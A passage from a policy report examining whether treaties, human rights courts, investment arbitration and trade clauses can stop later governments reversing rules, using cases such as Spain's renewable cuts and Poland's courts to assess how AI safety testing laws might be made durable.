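A few of the 66 work on AI, but none administers binding AI rules. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, has issued joint statements on AI. The United Nations University studies AI policy, and the UN System Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN agencies, coordinates those agencies' work on AI. No American AI rule depended on any of these bodies.

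### Five countries leave the landmine convention

The landmine convention of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and requires them to punish violations at home. A state can leave by giving the other parties six months' notice and a full explanation. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

Five countries that border Russia left the landmine convention in 2025 and 2026. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each exit took effect six months later. The governments argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation, and noted that Russia had never joined the convention. There was little domestic opposition. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18, and Lithuania's by 107 to none. In Latvia, protests helped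 stall the country's exit from the Istanbul Convention in autumn 2025, but its exit from the landmine convention met no comparable resistance.

Most parties in each country had changed their minds together, so these were not cases of a hostile successor undoing a rival's policy. A commitment device can do very little about such a broad shift, and arguably should not be designed to prevent one.

Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way because it was at war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it joined. Several parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension. The convention blocked withdrawal when Ukraine most wanted it, so Ukraine stopped complying by another route.

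### Notice periods against a four-year term

All the governments in the table serve terms of about four years. The third column shows how much of a term would remain if a government gave notice as early as the rules allowed.

| Exit | Wait the rules required | Term left after the earliest exit | What happened to domestic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US from Paris, 2020 | Three years from entry into force, then one year | 11 weeks | Power station rule repealed before notice |
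| US from Paris, 2026 | One year | Three years | Spending and tax credits cut during notice; basis for vehicle limits repealed just after exit |
| US from the WHO, 2026 | One year | Three years | No matching rule; funding stopped before exit |
| US from UNESCO, due 31 December 2026 | Until the end of the following year | Two years | No matching rule |
| Five states from the landmine convention, 2025–26 | Six months | Three and a half years | Ban ended with exit |

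The mine-ban convention's six-month notice period is the shortest in the table and the only one during which a domestic rule clearly stayed in place. Finland and Lithuania planned to start making mines in 2026, after they had left. The convention bans production outright, so starting earlier would have been an obvious breach, and waiting six months was only a small burden. The Paris Agreement's much longer wait did not delay any domestic repeal, because the agreement never required the rules that Trump wanted to remove.

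## Human rights treaties: courts that outlast governments

A government that stays in a treaty but breaks it may face no consequences unless somebody complains. Other governments seldom complain about human rights violations, because a state that mistreats its own citizens usually does its neighbours little direct harm. Most human rights agreements let one state bring a case against another, but Moravcsik notes that states almost never use this power. The Council of Europe's European Convention on Human Rights, opened for signature in 1950, also lets individuals bring cases against their own government.

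### How one person can challenge a government

A person who thinks their government has violated the convention must first try the courts at home. If that fails, they can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Its judgments bind the state, and a committee of the member governments checks whether the state complies. The court can award compensation, but only the government can repeal or restore a law.

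Governments usually comply, at least in stable democracies. In hundreds of cases they have changed their laws, reopened trials or paid damages. When the court ruled in 1999 against Britain's ban on gay people in the armed forces, the British government immediately said it would comply.

A new government may be able to replace its own country's judges or change the laws they apply, but it can't do that to the Strasbourg court, which has one judge from each member state. People can therefore keep enforcing the convention long after the ministers who signed it have left office.

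The system took decades to become this strong. At first, a state could join the convention without letting individuals file complaints or accepting the court's jurisdiction. Both became compulsory in 1998. The founding governments had argued over these two points in 1949 and 1950, and Moravcsik used their positions to test his theory of lock-in.

### Which governments wanted a binding court

Moravcsik counted a government as a supporter of binding enforcement only if it wanted both individual complaints and the court's jurisdiction to be compulsory.

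| Type of government | Supported binding enforcement | Did not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic since before 1920 | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Democratic since a date between 1920 and 1950 | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Not yet a stable democracy | None | Greece, Turkey |

West Germany took part without a vote, Luxembourg sometimes abstained, and Belgium changed sides late in the talks. Even so, if the seven supporters had been drawn at random from these 15 countries, they would have included all six new democracies only about once in 700 draws.

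Two rival theories explain this pattern poorly. The first is that powerful states impose human rights on weaker ones, but the great powers did not lead the campaign for a court. The United States was absent and Britain was opposed. The second is that governments join because they believe in human rights and persuade others to follow. The oldest democracies should then have led, but nearly all of them resisted.

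Lock-in explains the pattern better. The new democracies had strong extremist parties or recent memories of dictatorship, so they highly valued an outside check on future governments. The older democracies felt safe and worried mainly that foreign judges would strike down their laws. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's main French advocate, warned of fascism, Hitlerism and communism when the Communists were winning more votes than any other French party.

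British officials worried about much smaller dangers, such as cases brought by people whom one ministerial brief called "Communists, crooks, and cranks". Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told his negotiators to veto any compulsory right of individual complaint, even if Britain stood alone. Britain signed once the right of individual complaint and the court's jurisdiction were both optional, partly because it wanted the continental democracies to withstand communism. Ministers also realised that a future British government might have to accept the court's jurisdiction, so they sought a clause letting states leave on six months' notice.

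Moravcsik had confidential records only for Britain, which opposed binding enforcement. He inferred the supporters' motives from their votes and public speeches, which are weaker evidence.

A bigger problem, according to Hill's *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, is that some governments supported a strong court in negotiations without accepting its authority, or the reverse. Italy and France supported compulsory jurisdiction in 1950 but did not accept it until 1973 and 1974. Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had not supported it, accepted it by 1958, and even Britain did so in 1966.

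### Lock-in outside postwar Europe

Simmons looked for the same pattern worldwide and mostly didn't find it. She scored each country's commitment to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on a scale from no action, through signature and ratification, to optional extras such as letting individuals complain to a UN committee. Under the lock-in theory, new and unstable democracies should commit most deeply. But in her main model, the link with deeper commitment was nearly four times as strong for countries that had been democratic since the First World War as for democracies with a less stable past.

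Simmons also examined five other UN treaties. Only the torture convention fitted the lock-in explanation, and only slightly. What other governments in the region had done was a much better predictor of how far a country would commit itself, which suggests that governments influenced one another.

But UN treaties may be the wrong place to look for lock-in. Their committees can't issue binding judgments, so a government that wants to restrain its successors has little reason to choose one of these treaties.

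Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, scored the sovereignty costs of 57 organisations and 36 UN treaties from 0 to 10, based on features such as precise rules, formal reporting, and the power to expel members or rule on violations. The League of Arab States scored 2, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe scored 8. Between 1945 and 2000, countries that had recently moved towards democracy were no more likely than others to join human rights institutions in general, but the ones they joined were more demanding. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that the sovereignty costs were roughly double, but their main coefficient, 0.293, implies an increase of only about a third (e^0.293 ≈ 1.34).

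Their explanation also allows for motives other than lock-in. Established democracies often reward new ones for joining, for instance with the prospect of EU membership. The result held with EU members removed from the data, but that test would still include countries hoping to join the EU.

Hill objects that their scale mixes very different bodies, even counting NATO as a human rights organisation. He studied a simpler decision, whether a state accepted the jurisdiction of the European court or the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. His data cover 41 European states up to 1998 and 29 American states up to 2004. His model includes both a country's democracy score and its square, to test whether acceptance is most likely at middling scores.

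Acceptance was indeed highest among weak or recent democracies, and the pattern was clearer in the Americas than in Europe. Uruguay accepted the Inter-American Court about seven weeks after inaugurating its first elected president since military rule, and Chile did so five months after its return to elected government. The United States and Canada have never accepted it. The UN covenant contains nearly the same rights but has no court, and Hill found no such pattern among the countries that ratified it. Communist Poland, Hungary and the Soviet Union all did.

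Together, these studies make it fairly likely that some governments join human rights courts to restrain their successors. They provide much less evidence about whether this works, because they follow countries only until they join and don't cover a later government's attempt to reverse course.

Moravcsik argued in *Explaining International Human Rights Regimes* (1995) that the European system mostly improved countries that were already democratic. It worked through domestic judges and public opinion, which a dictator can suppress. In Greece, for example, the European Convention on Human Rights did not stop army officers from seizing power in 1967, the kind of takeover its founders had feared most. Four other members of the Council of Europe brought a case against the new regime. Greece left the Council and renounced the convention in December 1969, and it returned only after the regime fell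 in 1974.

### The Philippines and the death penalty

The Philippines is a better test, because an elected president openly wanted to undo a policy that a treaty clearly required. The country had already restored the death penalty once, in 1993, and executed seven men. Congress abolished it again on 24 June 2006, and on 20 November 2007 the Philippines ratified the UN covenant's protocol forbidding executions, according to PhilRights' *Statement During the Public Hearing on the Re-imposition of the Death Penalty* (2014).

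The protocol covers almost all of the domestic rule and has no exit clause. The International Commission of Jurists (2017), an organisation of judges and lawyers, argued in a memo that the Philippines could not withdraw from it. The memo used the reasoning that the UN Human Rights Committee had used against North Korea's attempt to leave the covenant.

Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 after promising to bring executions back. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in March 2017 by 217 votes to 54. The speaker then stripped several opponents of the bill of their leadership posts, including Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, who had signed the law abolishing the death penalty as president in 2006.

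The protocol mattered more in the Senate. At a hearing on 7 February 2017, Senator Franklin Drilon asked the Justice Department's representative how Congress could pass the bill without breaking the protocol. The official admitted he couldn't say how the country would "get out of this bind", as Fonbuena reported in *Gov't lawyer fails to defend death penalty bill in Senate*. The committee's chair, Richard Gordon, suspended the hearing until the department sent a position paper. Drilon also warned that Philippine exporters might lose their tariff-free access to the EU if the country broke the protocol, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Senate suspends death penalty hearing indefinitely*.

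A week later, 14 of the 24 senators had taken the position that leaving any treaty required the Senate's consent, the Inquirer reported in *Senate nod needed to end treaty, says resolution*. The Senate never passed the death penalty bill. Duterte asked for the death penalty again in his 2020 State of the Nation Address, and Gordon again pointed to the protocol, according to the Inquirer's *Gordon warning*. The death penalty had not been restored when Duterte left office in 2022.

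The bill faced obstacles besides the treaty. Drilon and the Catholic Church opposed the death penalty regardless of the treaty. Filipino senators are also elected nationwide, which makes them less dependent on the president than House members are. Supporters of the bill disputed the legal case against it, arguing that the constitution lets Congress restore the penalty and outranks any treaty (an argument in the Inquirer's *Death penalty*). Gordon himself said the case against the bill was not "ironclad". Some senators may have used the protocol as a respectable reason to delay a bill they already disliked.

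In March 2018 Duterte announced that the Philippines would leave the International Criminal Court, which was examining killings in his campaign against illegal drugs. The court's founding treaty allows exit on one year's notice, and the country was out by March 2019 without a Senate vote. The death penalty protocol has no exit clause, and that may have made a difference. The comparison is rough, though, because Duterte needed the Senate to pass a law before he could restore executions, while leaving the court took only a letter.

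The protocol probably contributed to the bill's failure by influencing senators rather than judges. But it protected only the formal ban on executions. By the government's own count, police killed more than 6,000 people in anti-drug operations during Duterte's presidency, while that ban stayed in place.

The International Criminal Court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before the Philippines' withdrawal took effect, so it could still pursue Rodrigo Duterte after he left office. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested him and sent him to The Hague. The arrest depended on his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who had fallen out with the Duterte family; a less hostile president could have protected him.

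### Hungary and Poland

Hungary and Poland belonged to two strong legal systems when their governments weakened the independence of their courts. Individuals could take either country to the human rights court in Strasbourg, and the European Commission could take either to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution. Parliament then cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them in 2012. The Court of Justice ruled that November that the change was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary raised the age and offered the judges reinstatement or compensation, but most did not return. Those who had led courts could return to those positions only if they were still vacant.

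The new laws also removed András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, three and a half years before his term ended. He had criticised the government's changes to the courts. Baka took his case to the Strasbourg court and won in 2016. It ordered Hungary to pay him €70,000 in damages plus his costs. He did not get his job back, and his term would already have ended by the time of the ruling.

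Poland's judges fared better in one case because the Court of Justice acted sooner. In 2018 the Law and Justice government lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which affected about a third of them. In October the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the lower age while the case continued. Parliament reversed the change within weeks, and the judges went back to work.

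A similar power could matter for AI safety. If a new government dismissed its AI inspectors, an immediate order to keep them would help far more than a judgment four years later, after the inspectors had found other jobs.

Poland was much less compliant over a new chamber that disciplined judges, sometimes for the content of their rulings. In July 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work, and in October it imposed a fine of €1 million a day for not complying. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from the EU funds Poland was due. The government abolished the chamber in July 2022 but replaced it with another whose independence critics also doubted. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had filled with its own choices, declared that parts of the European Convention conflicted with the Polish constitution. Although the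 government had no power over the judges in Strasbourg, it could influence the domestic judges who might have applied their rulings.

The EU also withheld much larger sums. In 2022 it approved about €35 billion in grants and loans to help Poland recover from the pandemic, but tied payment to changes in the disciplinary system. The government made some changes, but not enough to get the main payments, and lost its majority in the October 2023 election. The new government under Donald Tusk presented a plan to restore judicial independence, and in February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion in recovery and regional funds. Most of the old laws were still in force, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, later blocked the main court bills. The election changed Polish policy more than the withheld money did, though the missing funds gave the opposition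 a campaign issue.

In Hungary, the EU's withholding of money led to a new law without a change of government. EU governments froze €6.3 billion in December 2022, and the Commission held back most of the country's other regional funds. In May 2023 Hungary's parliament gave more power to a council elected by judges. The Commission then released about €10 billion that December, the day before a summit at which the EU needed Prime Minister Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release. The timing suggests a weakness in this method, because a government can use its veto on other matters to bargain for the money.

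Neither country left the EU or the convention. Outside pressure protected some judges and forced some changes to the law, but it did not stop either government from gaining more control over the courts. The financial pressure depended on the EU paying large sums to its poorer members, and no existing AI agreement gives anyone comparable leverage.

### Repubblika and the rule against going backwards

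The Court of Justice moved closer to outright lock-in in April 2021, in a case about Malta. Repubblika, a Maltese campaign group, had challenged the prime minister's power to choose judges. The court held that a state which joins the EU freely commits itself to the Union's founding values, including the rule of law. The state therefore can't later change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law.

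Under a non-regression rule, a government can breach its obligations by weakening its own law, even if other members never had one as good. The tobacco convention, by contrast, sets a minimum standard, which left New Zealand free to repeal its stricter ban.

Malta still won. It had joined the EU in 2004 and improved its protection in 2016 by adding a committee to vet candidates for judge. The case therefore didn't test whether a country may undo improvements it made after joining, although the ruling's wording seems broad enough to forbid that too. The court used the same principle against Poland's disciplinary rules three months later.

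The ruling would not protect an AI testing law. It rests on the rule of law, which the EU's founding treaty names as a basic value, and the court has applied it mainly to the independence of judges. It also restrains member states, not the EU legislature. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to write their own non-regression clause, and governments might then hesitate to adopt strict rules they could never relax.

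### Who could sue over a catastrophic risk?

Some AI rules would suit a human rights court well. If a government repealed limits on automated decisions about welfare benefits, a person who then lost benefits because of a faulty system could show exactly how it had harmed them. Such a person is much harder to find when a government repeals a rule against catastrophic risk, such as a duty to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

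Suppose, for illustration, that in a country of 60 million, the repeal raises the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Expected deaths rise by 1,000 a year. But each resident's yearly risk of death rises by only about 1 in 60,000, and nobody can say who would die.

The Strasbourg court accepts applications only from people who claim to be victims of a violation, and generally refuses complaints made on behalf of the public. In 1997 it ruled against people living near a Swiss nuclear power station who wanted a judge to hear their objections to its new operating licence. They had not shown that the station exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger. Opponents of repealing an AI testing law would have even more trouble, since they couldn't point to a particular plant or group of neighbours.

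After a disaster, the victims are easy to identify. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, including nine relatives of a man who took Turkey to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in 2004 that states must regulate dangerous activities to protect life, and that Turkey had failed to act on a warning from experts. That duty could plausibly extend to dangerous AI. But the ruling came 11 years after the explosion, and compensation is little use after a catastrophe that a testing rule was meant to prevent.

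In April 2024 the court ruled that Switzerland had done too little to protect people from climate change. It rejected the complaints of four elderly women because they had not shown that they were affected severely enough as individuals, but it allowed their association, which had more than 2,000 members, to sue on behalf of people at risk. An association concerned with AI safety could try the same argument, but it might well fail, because the judges tied this exception to the special features of climate change and had decades of scientific evidence on the harm.

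Even a successful claim might not bring back the repealed law. The court left Switzerland wide freedom to choose its climate measures, so a government that lost an AI case could probably replace mandatory testing with some other safeguard. People abroad might be unable to challenge a government that let its companies release a dangerous model, even if they faced the same danger as its own citizens. On the day of the Swiss ruling, the court threw out a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other states, partly because the other states had no jurisdiction over them.

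None of this would help against the governments of the two leading AI countries. The United States has not accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, and China belongs to no regional human rights court.

A treaty could solve the lack of a claimant by letting campaign groups or an independent official sue without showing personal harm. Repubblika could bring its case only because Maltese law lets anyone challenge a law's validity without showing such harm. Without a provision like this, the claimant with the clearest loss might be a company. For example, if a firm had spent €50 million on a testing laboratory because the law required developers to use one, it could show a judge exactly what the repeal had cost it.

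## Investment treaties: making reversal expensive

A foreign company whose testing laboratory lost its business when an AI law was repealed might not have to rely on the country's own courts. More than 3,000 investment treaties let foreign investors claim compensation from a state that has treated them unfairly. Arbitrators decide these claims and can award very large sums.

### How an investor makes a state pay

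The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which covers energy investments in Europe and parts of Asia, works like most investment treaties. The US appeals court ruling in *NextEra Energy Global Holdings B.V. v. Kingdom of Spain* (D.C. Circuit, 2024) describes the process. A state that joins the treaty agrees in advance to arbitrate disputes with investors from other member countries, so an investor can bring a claim without asking its own government for help. The claim often goes to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, where a tribunal usually has three arbitrators. If they find a breach, they normally order the state to pay damages and leave the new policy in place.

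If a losing state refuses to pay, two other treaties, the ICSID Convention and the New York Convention, oblige courts in most countries to recognise the award. Once a court confirms the award, turning it into an ordinary judgment, the investor can try to seize the state's commercial property in that country, such as rent or fees that companies owe the state.

Most claims rest on a promise of "fair and equitable treatment". This broad standard forbids a state to treat investors arbitrarily or to defeat their legitimate expectations, which are those the state created and the investors reasonably relied on when they invested. A written promise to a particular company is a strong basis for such an expectation. Tribunals disagree about when a general law, which is a weaker basis, is enough.

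A state can still face claims after it leaves the treaty. A survival clause keeps some treaty obligations in force for years after withdrawal, and the Energy Charter Treaty's clause protects existing investments for 20 years. Italy's withdrawal took effect in January 2016. The next year a British oil company, Rockhopper, filed a claim over a ban on drilling near the coast, and in 2022 it won about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the survival clause. Because 20 years is five four-year terms, a new government can't wait out the clause as it could a one-year notice period.

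### Spain cuts its renewable energy payments

The largest test of this system began when Spain rolled back a public programme that investors had relied on. In 2007 a Socialist government offered generous payments for renewable electricity. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025), producers could choose either a fixed price per kilowatt-hour, which rose each year with consumer prices, or a premium on top of the market price. Spain set the rates so that solar thermal plants would return up to 8 percent with the fixed price, or between 7 and 11 percent with the premium. Electricity customers paid for the scheme through network charges. Under the 2007 decree, later tariff revisions would not apply to plants already running.

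Foreign companies invested heavily. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Dutch subsidiaries of the American company NextEra invested about €750 million, and the Luxembourg company 9REN invested about €211 million.

The financial crisis then hit when Spain's electricity system was already running large deficits. The Socialist government made the first cuts itself in 2010, when it limited the hours for which solar plants could collect the tariff. The conservative People's Party won the election of November 2011 and went much further. It taxed electricity generation at 7 percent, ended support for power that solar thermal plants made with gas, and adjusted tariffs for inflation using a lower index than the consumer price index. In July 2013 it abolished the 2007 scheme.

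Spain completed the replacement in June 2014. It pays existing plants enough for a standard plant to earn a 7.398 percent return over its whole life, so plants that had earned a lot under the old tariffs could receive little or nothing more.

Foreign investors brought more than 50 claims against Spain under the Energy Charter Treaty, worth over €10 billion in total (Silván and Manzanedo 2025, *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*). Spanish investors couldn't use the treaty against their own government, and Spain's highest courts upheld the cuts.

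The tribunals disagreed, although they were judging much the same reforms. Some read the 2007 decree as a promise to keep the tariffs for existing plants. Others thought investors could expect only a reasonable return, which led to smaller awards or none. The table gives examples from *Spain*, a case list kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency.

| Investor | Claimed (€ million) | Outcome |
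|---|---|---|
| Cordoba Beheer (Netherlands) | 6.9 | 6.8 awarded |
| Biram (Germany and Britain) | 69.0 | 47.3 awarded |
| EDF (France) | 52.8 | 29.6 awarded |
| Mitsui (Japan) | 199.0 | 31.5 awarded |
| Portigon (Germany) | 122.8 | Breach found, no damages |
| FREIF Eurowind (Britain) | 99.4 | All claims dismissed |
| Sapec (Belgium) | 27.4 | Tribunal declined jurisdiction |

These seven investors asked for €577 million and won €115 million, about a fifth. They are not a random sample, and some other investors did better. NextEra won €290 million, the largest award against Spain in these disputes.

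### Why Spain has not paid

Most of the claimants came from other EU countries, and EU law gave Spain two reasons not to pay them.

The first objection concerns who may interpret EU law. In the *Achmea* case of 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may not agree to arbitrate disputes with one another's investors. Such disputes can raise questions of EU law, which arbitrators, unlike national judges, can't refer to the Court of Justice. In 2021 the court applied the same reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty. Arbitrators mostly rejected this objection, because nothing in the treaty's text excludes disputes inside the EU.

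Spain's other defence is that payment would be illegal state aid. EU countries need the European Commission's approval before subsidising companies in ways that could distort competition, and Spain never asked for approval of the 2007 scheme. In the Commission's view, damages for the loss of an unapproved subsidy are also an unapproved subsidy. In March 2025 the Commission applied this reasoning to a €101 million award won by the infrastructure investor Antin. It forbade Spain to pay the award, told it to try to stop Antin from collecting anywhere in the world, and ordered it to recover any money that a foreign court might seize.

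Investors went to courts outside the EU instead. One group transferred its award to a Delaware company, Blasket Renewable Investments, to keep it out of reach of Dutch judges. In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that American courts have jurisdiction to confirm the awards. Mealey's *United States Says High Court Need Not Review Intra-EU Arbitration Against Spain* (2026) reported that the US government called this ruling "incorrect" but advised the Supreme Court not to take the case. The Supreme Court refused Spain's appeal on 29 June 2026. An investor with a confirmed award must still overcome a separate immunity that protects a state's property from seizure, according to Troutman's *After Twin Cert Denials, D.C. Courts Cement Path for Enforcing Arbitral Awards* (2026).

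American courts issued four more judgments against Spain in October 2026, bringing the total to 13, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). Later that month, Spain also lost in Singapore over NextEra's award. The companies counted 27 unpaid awards against Spain worth about €1.75 billion, plus more than €595 million in financing and legal costs, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026).

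Collecting the money has been difficult. Grace's *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 investors obtained measures in Belgium against the fees airlines pay to use Spanish airspace. But on 23 October Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026) reported that a Belgian court had sided with Spain against Blasket and that Spain had recovered €75.7 million.

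Spain has also left the Energy Charter Treaty. It gave notice on 16 April 2024, and the exit took effect a year later. Under the survival clause, investments made before the exit took effect keep their protection until April 2045. The EU and its members say the arbitration clause never covered disputes between them, so they don't accept that it survives for EU investors. Japanese and Swiss investors don't face that objection.

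### The cuts stood

The treaty did not restore the 2007 tariffs for any producer. The dispute was about compensation, and Spain still pays renewable producers under the scheme that replaced the tariffs. By the test used for AI rules, the treaty failed to lock in the tariffs, because a government that wanted to roll them back did so.

A later decision suggests that the claims had some influence on policy. In November 2019, when the return for existing plants was due to fall to about 7.1 percent, a new Socialist government let their owners keep 7.398 percent until 2031. Investors with arbitration claims could keep the higher rate only if they gave up their claims and any compensation. Without the threat of more awards, Spain might have cut the rate for everyone.

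Arbitration is also too slow to deter a government that thinks mainly about the next election. The People's Party passed its main cuts in 2013, and Spain lost its first case over them in May 2017. Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy lost office in June 2018, before Spain had paid any of the awards, so his government benefited from the cuts and left later governments to pay for them.

### Do investors believe the promise?

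The promise of compensation could also help before any rollback, by persuading companies that it is safe to invest. Once a company has built a solar plant, it can't move it, and the government may be tempted to offer worse terms. This is the time inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described. If investment treaties solve it, countries that sign them should attract more foreign investment.

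Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2020), in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, combined 2,107 estimates of this effect from 74 studies, with data from 1970 to 2017. The studies measured investment in different ways, so the three economists converted each result into a partial correlation. This shows how closely treaties and investment move together after allowing for the other factors in the study, on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula is

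r = t / √(t² + df),

where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations. With 10,000 degrees of freedom, a t of 2 is just enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance, but it gives an r of only 0.02.

After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, Brada and colleagues put the overall effect between 0.018 and 0.021. By a common standard in economics, anything under 0.07 is very small. They conclude that the effect is small enough to be considered zero.

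Investment treaties could still increase foreign investment by an amount that current methods are too weak to detect. Only about a tenth of the estimates came from analyses with enough statistical power, and data on foreign investment are often poor. The effect was also less likely to be negligible for investment from advanced economies, where most foreign AI investors would come from.

Investors may have good reasons to give the treaties little weight. Arbitration can cost more than $5 million, investors win no more than about half the time, and those who win are often awarded less than they claimed. A company deciding whether to build an AI testing laboratory abroad would probably care much more about whether both main parties supported the testing law.

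### AI safety rules put investors on the other side

Spain's programme paid investors, so they lost money when the government withdrew it, whereas most AI safety rules cost investors money. If a foreign developer spends €20 million a year to comply with a testing law, repeal saves it that money, and it has no loss to claim for. But if a government introduces a stricter law that keeps the developer's new model off the market, it may have a claim.

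Investment treaties could therefore make loose AI rules more durable than strict ones. If one government repeals a testing law, foreign developers may then build data centres and products that depend on the looser rules. A later government that wants to restore the law may face treaty claims from those developers, although the first government faced none for repealing it. Trade agreements that limit governments' demands for source code can have a similar effect.

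The American companies that build many of the leading models can't always use this route, because the United States has no treaty with Britain, France or Germany that lets investors take those governments to arbitration. A company can sometimes get around this by investing through a subsidiary in a third country.

Regulatory chill is the fear that governments will avoid strict rules because of possible claims. The best-known test of this fear came from tobacco companies. In 2010 Philip Morris, acting through Swiss companies, brought a claim against Uruguay under that country's investment treaty with Switzerland. It objected to a rule allowing only one version of each cigarette brand and another requiring health warnings to cover 80 percent of the packet.

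Uruguay won in July 2016. The tribunal held that companies can't expect the law on a harmful product to stay the same unless the state has specifically promised that it will. It also gave health authorities wide discretion and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

The claim may still have come close to getting the rules weakened. A new president, José Mujica, took office a few days after Philip Morris filed it, and in July 2010 his government said it would relax both rules. It dropped the plan after health campaigners protested and the charity of Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, offered to help with legal costs. A small country without a rich ally might have settled.

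New Zealand's experience is clearer evidence of chill. In February 2013 its government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes, but would first wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's similar law. Philip Morris was suing under Australia's investment treaty with Hong Kong, and several countries had complained to the World Trade Organization. New Zealand's parliament gave the bill a first reading in February 2014 and then left it for more than two years. The tribunal in the Australian case dismissed Philip Morris's claim in December 2015, because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary in order to sue. New Zealand passed its law in September 2016, and plain packaging began in March 2018.

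The threat of claims delayed New Zealand's plain packaging law by years but didn't stop it. Parliament acted while the trade complaints were still undecided, so the end of the investor's case probably mattered, though we can't separate the effects of the two threats precisely. Britain and Ireland, by contrast, passed theirs in March 2015, while Philip Morris's cases against Australia and Uruguay were still open.

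Research on Canada, which foreign investors have sued many times, is also mixed. In 2014, Christine Côté found little sign that investment treaties had held back Canadian health, safety and environmental regulation. In 2016, Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott, who interviewed officials in Ontario, reported that ministries had begun checking proposed rules for the risk of trade and investment claims. Both findings could be right, since officials can check for legal risk without dropping many proposals. The full effect is hard to measure because rules that nobody proposed leave no record.

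The evidence suggests that regulatory chill mostly delays rules and rarely prevents them. But a three-year delay would matter more for AI than for cigarettes, because an AI testing law could be out of date before it took effect.

### When a safety rule has investors of its own

Some companies do lose money when a government relaxes AI safety rules, because a testing law creates customers for auditors, evaluation laboratories and security firms. If a foreign firm owned the €50 million laboratory in the earlier example, its position after repeal would be much like that of a solar company in Spain.

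The laboratory would have a weaker case, though, unless the government had made it a promise. Spain's decree set prices for particular plants and stated that later revisions would not affect them. An ordinary testing law doesn't specify how long it will last, and the Uruguay ruling suggests that investors can't expect such a law to stay unchanged. A long-term contract or licence would help the laboratory's case much more.

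The compensation might also be too small to change a government's mind. NextEra's award was about 39 percent of what it had invested, and 9REN's was about 19 percent. At those rates the laboratory would win between about €10 million and €19 million, which would matter little to a government that thought the testing law was costing its AI industry hundreds of millions a year. An auditor's losses may be lower still because, unlike a solar plant, its staff and software can move to another country.

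Unlike most other ways of protecting a rule, compensation can apply when a government hollows out the rule without repealing it. If the testing law stays in force but hardly any model needs a test, a testing laboratory can use its accounts to show that it has lost its customers.

A government could try to use investment treaties by giving foreign auditors long contracts with fixed compensation for early cancellation. The public would then have to keep paying for the auditors' tests, or pay to cancel the contracts, even if better tests became available.

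## Pressure from other governments: trade clauses and reciprocity

Other governments can punish a rollback in ways that investors can't. If a country drops an AI safety rule it had promised to keep, its trading partners can raise tariffs on its goods. If the rule was a limit that its rivals had also accepted, they can drop it too.

### A promise not to lower standards

When Britain left the European Union, EU governments feared that British companies would undercut European ones under looser labour and environmental rules. The 2020 trade agreement between the two sides therefore contains non-regression clauses. Article 391, reproduced in Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change*, forbids either side from weakening its environmental protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties". Article 387 does the same for labour standards.

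These clauses cover repeal, and they also treat a failure to enforce a law effectively as weakening it. But they protect only the standards in place at the end of 2020, so either side may undo later improvements. A government that thinks the other has broken the promise can ask for consultations and then for a panel of experts. If the panel agrees and the other side still does nothing, the complaining government can suspend some of its own obligations, for example by imposing tariffs.

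The condition about trade is the weak point. In 2023 Britain passed a law that let employers in some public services, such as health, education and transport, require certain staff to work during strikes. When the EU raised concerns that October, Britain replied that the law did not affect trade or investment. This was plausible because ambulance crews and schools hardly compete with foreign companies. The EU took the complaint no further. A Labour government later repealed the law, but Labour had promised to do so before it won the 2024 election, so the trade agreement probably had little to do with the repeal.

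The agreement also lets either side take "rebalancing" measures when large differences between their rules materially affect trade, even if neither has broken a commitment. A country could face tariffs for keeping its rules unchanged after its partner tightened its own. Neither side has used this power.

### The United States loses to Guatemala

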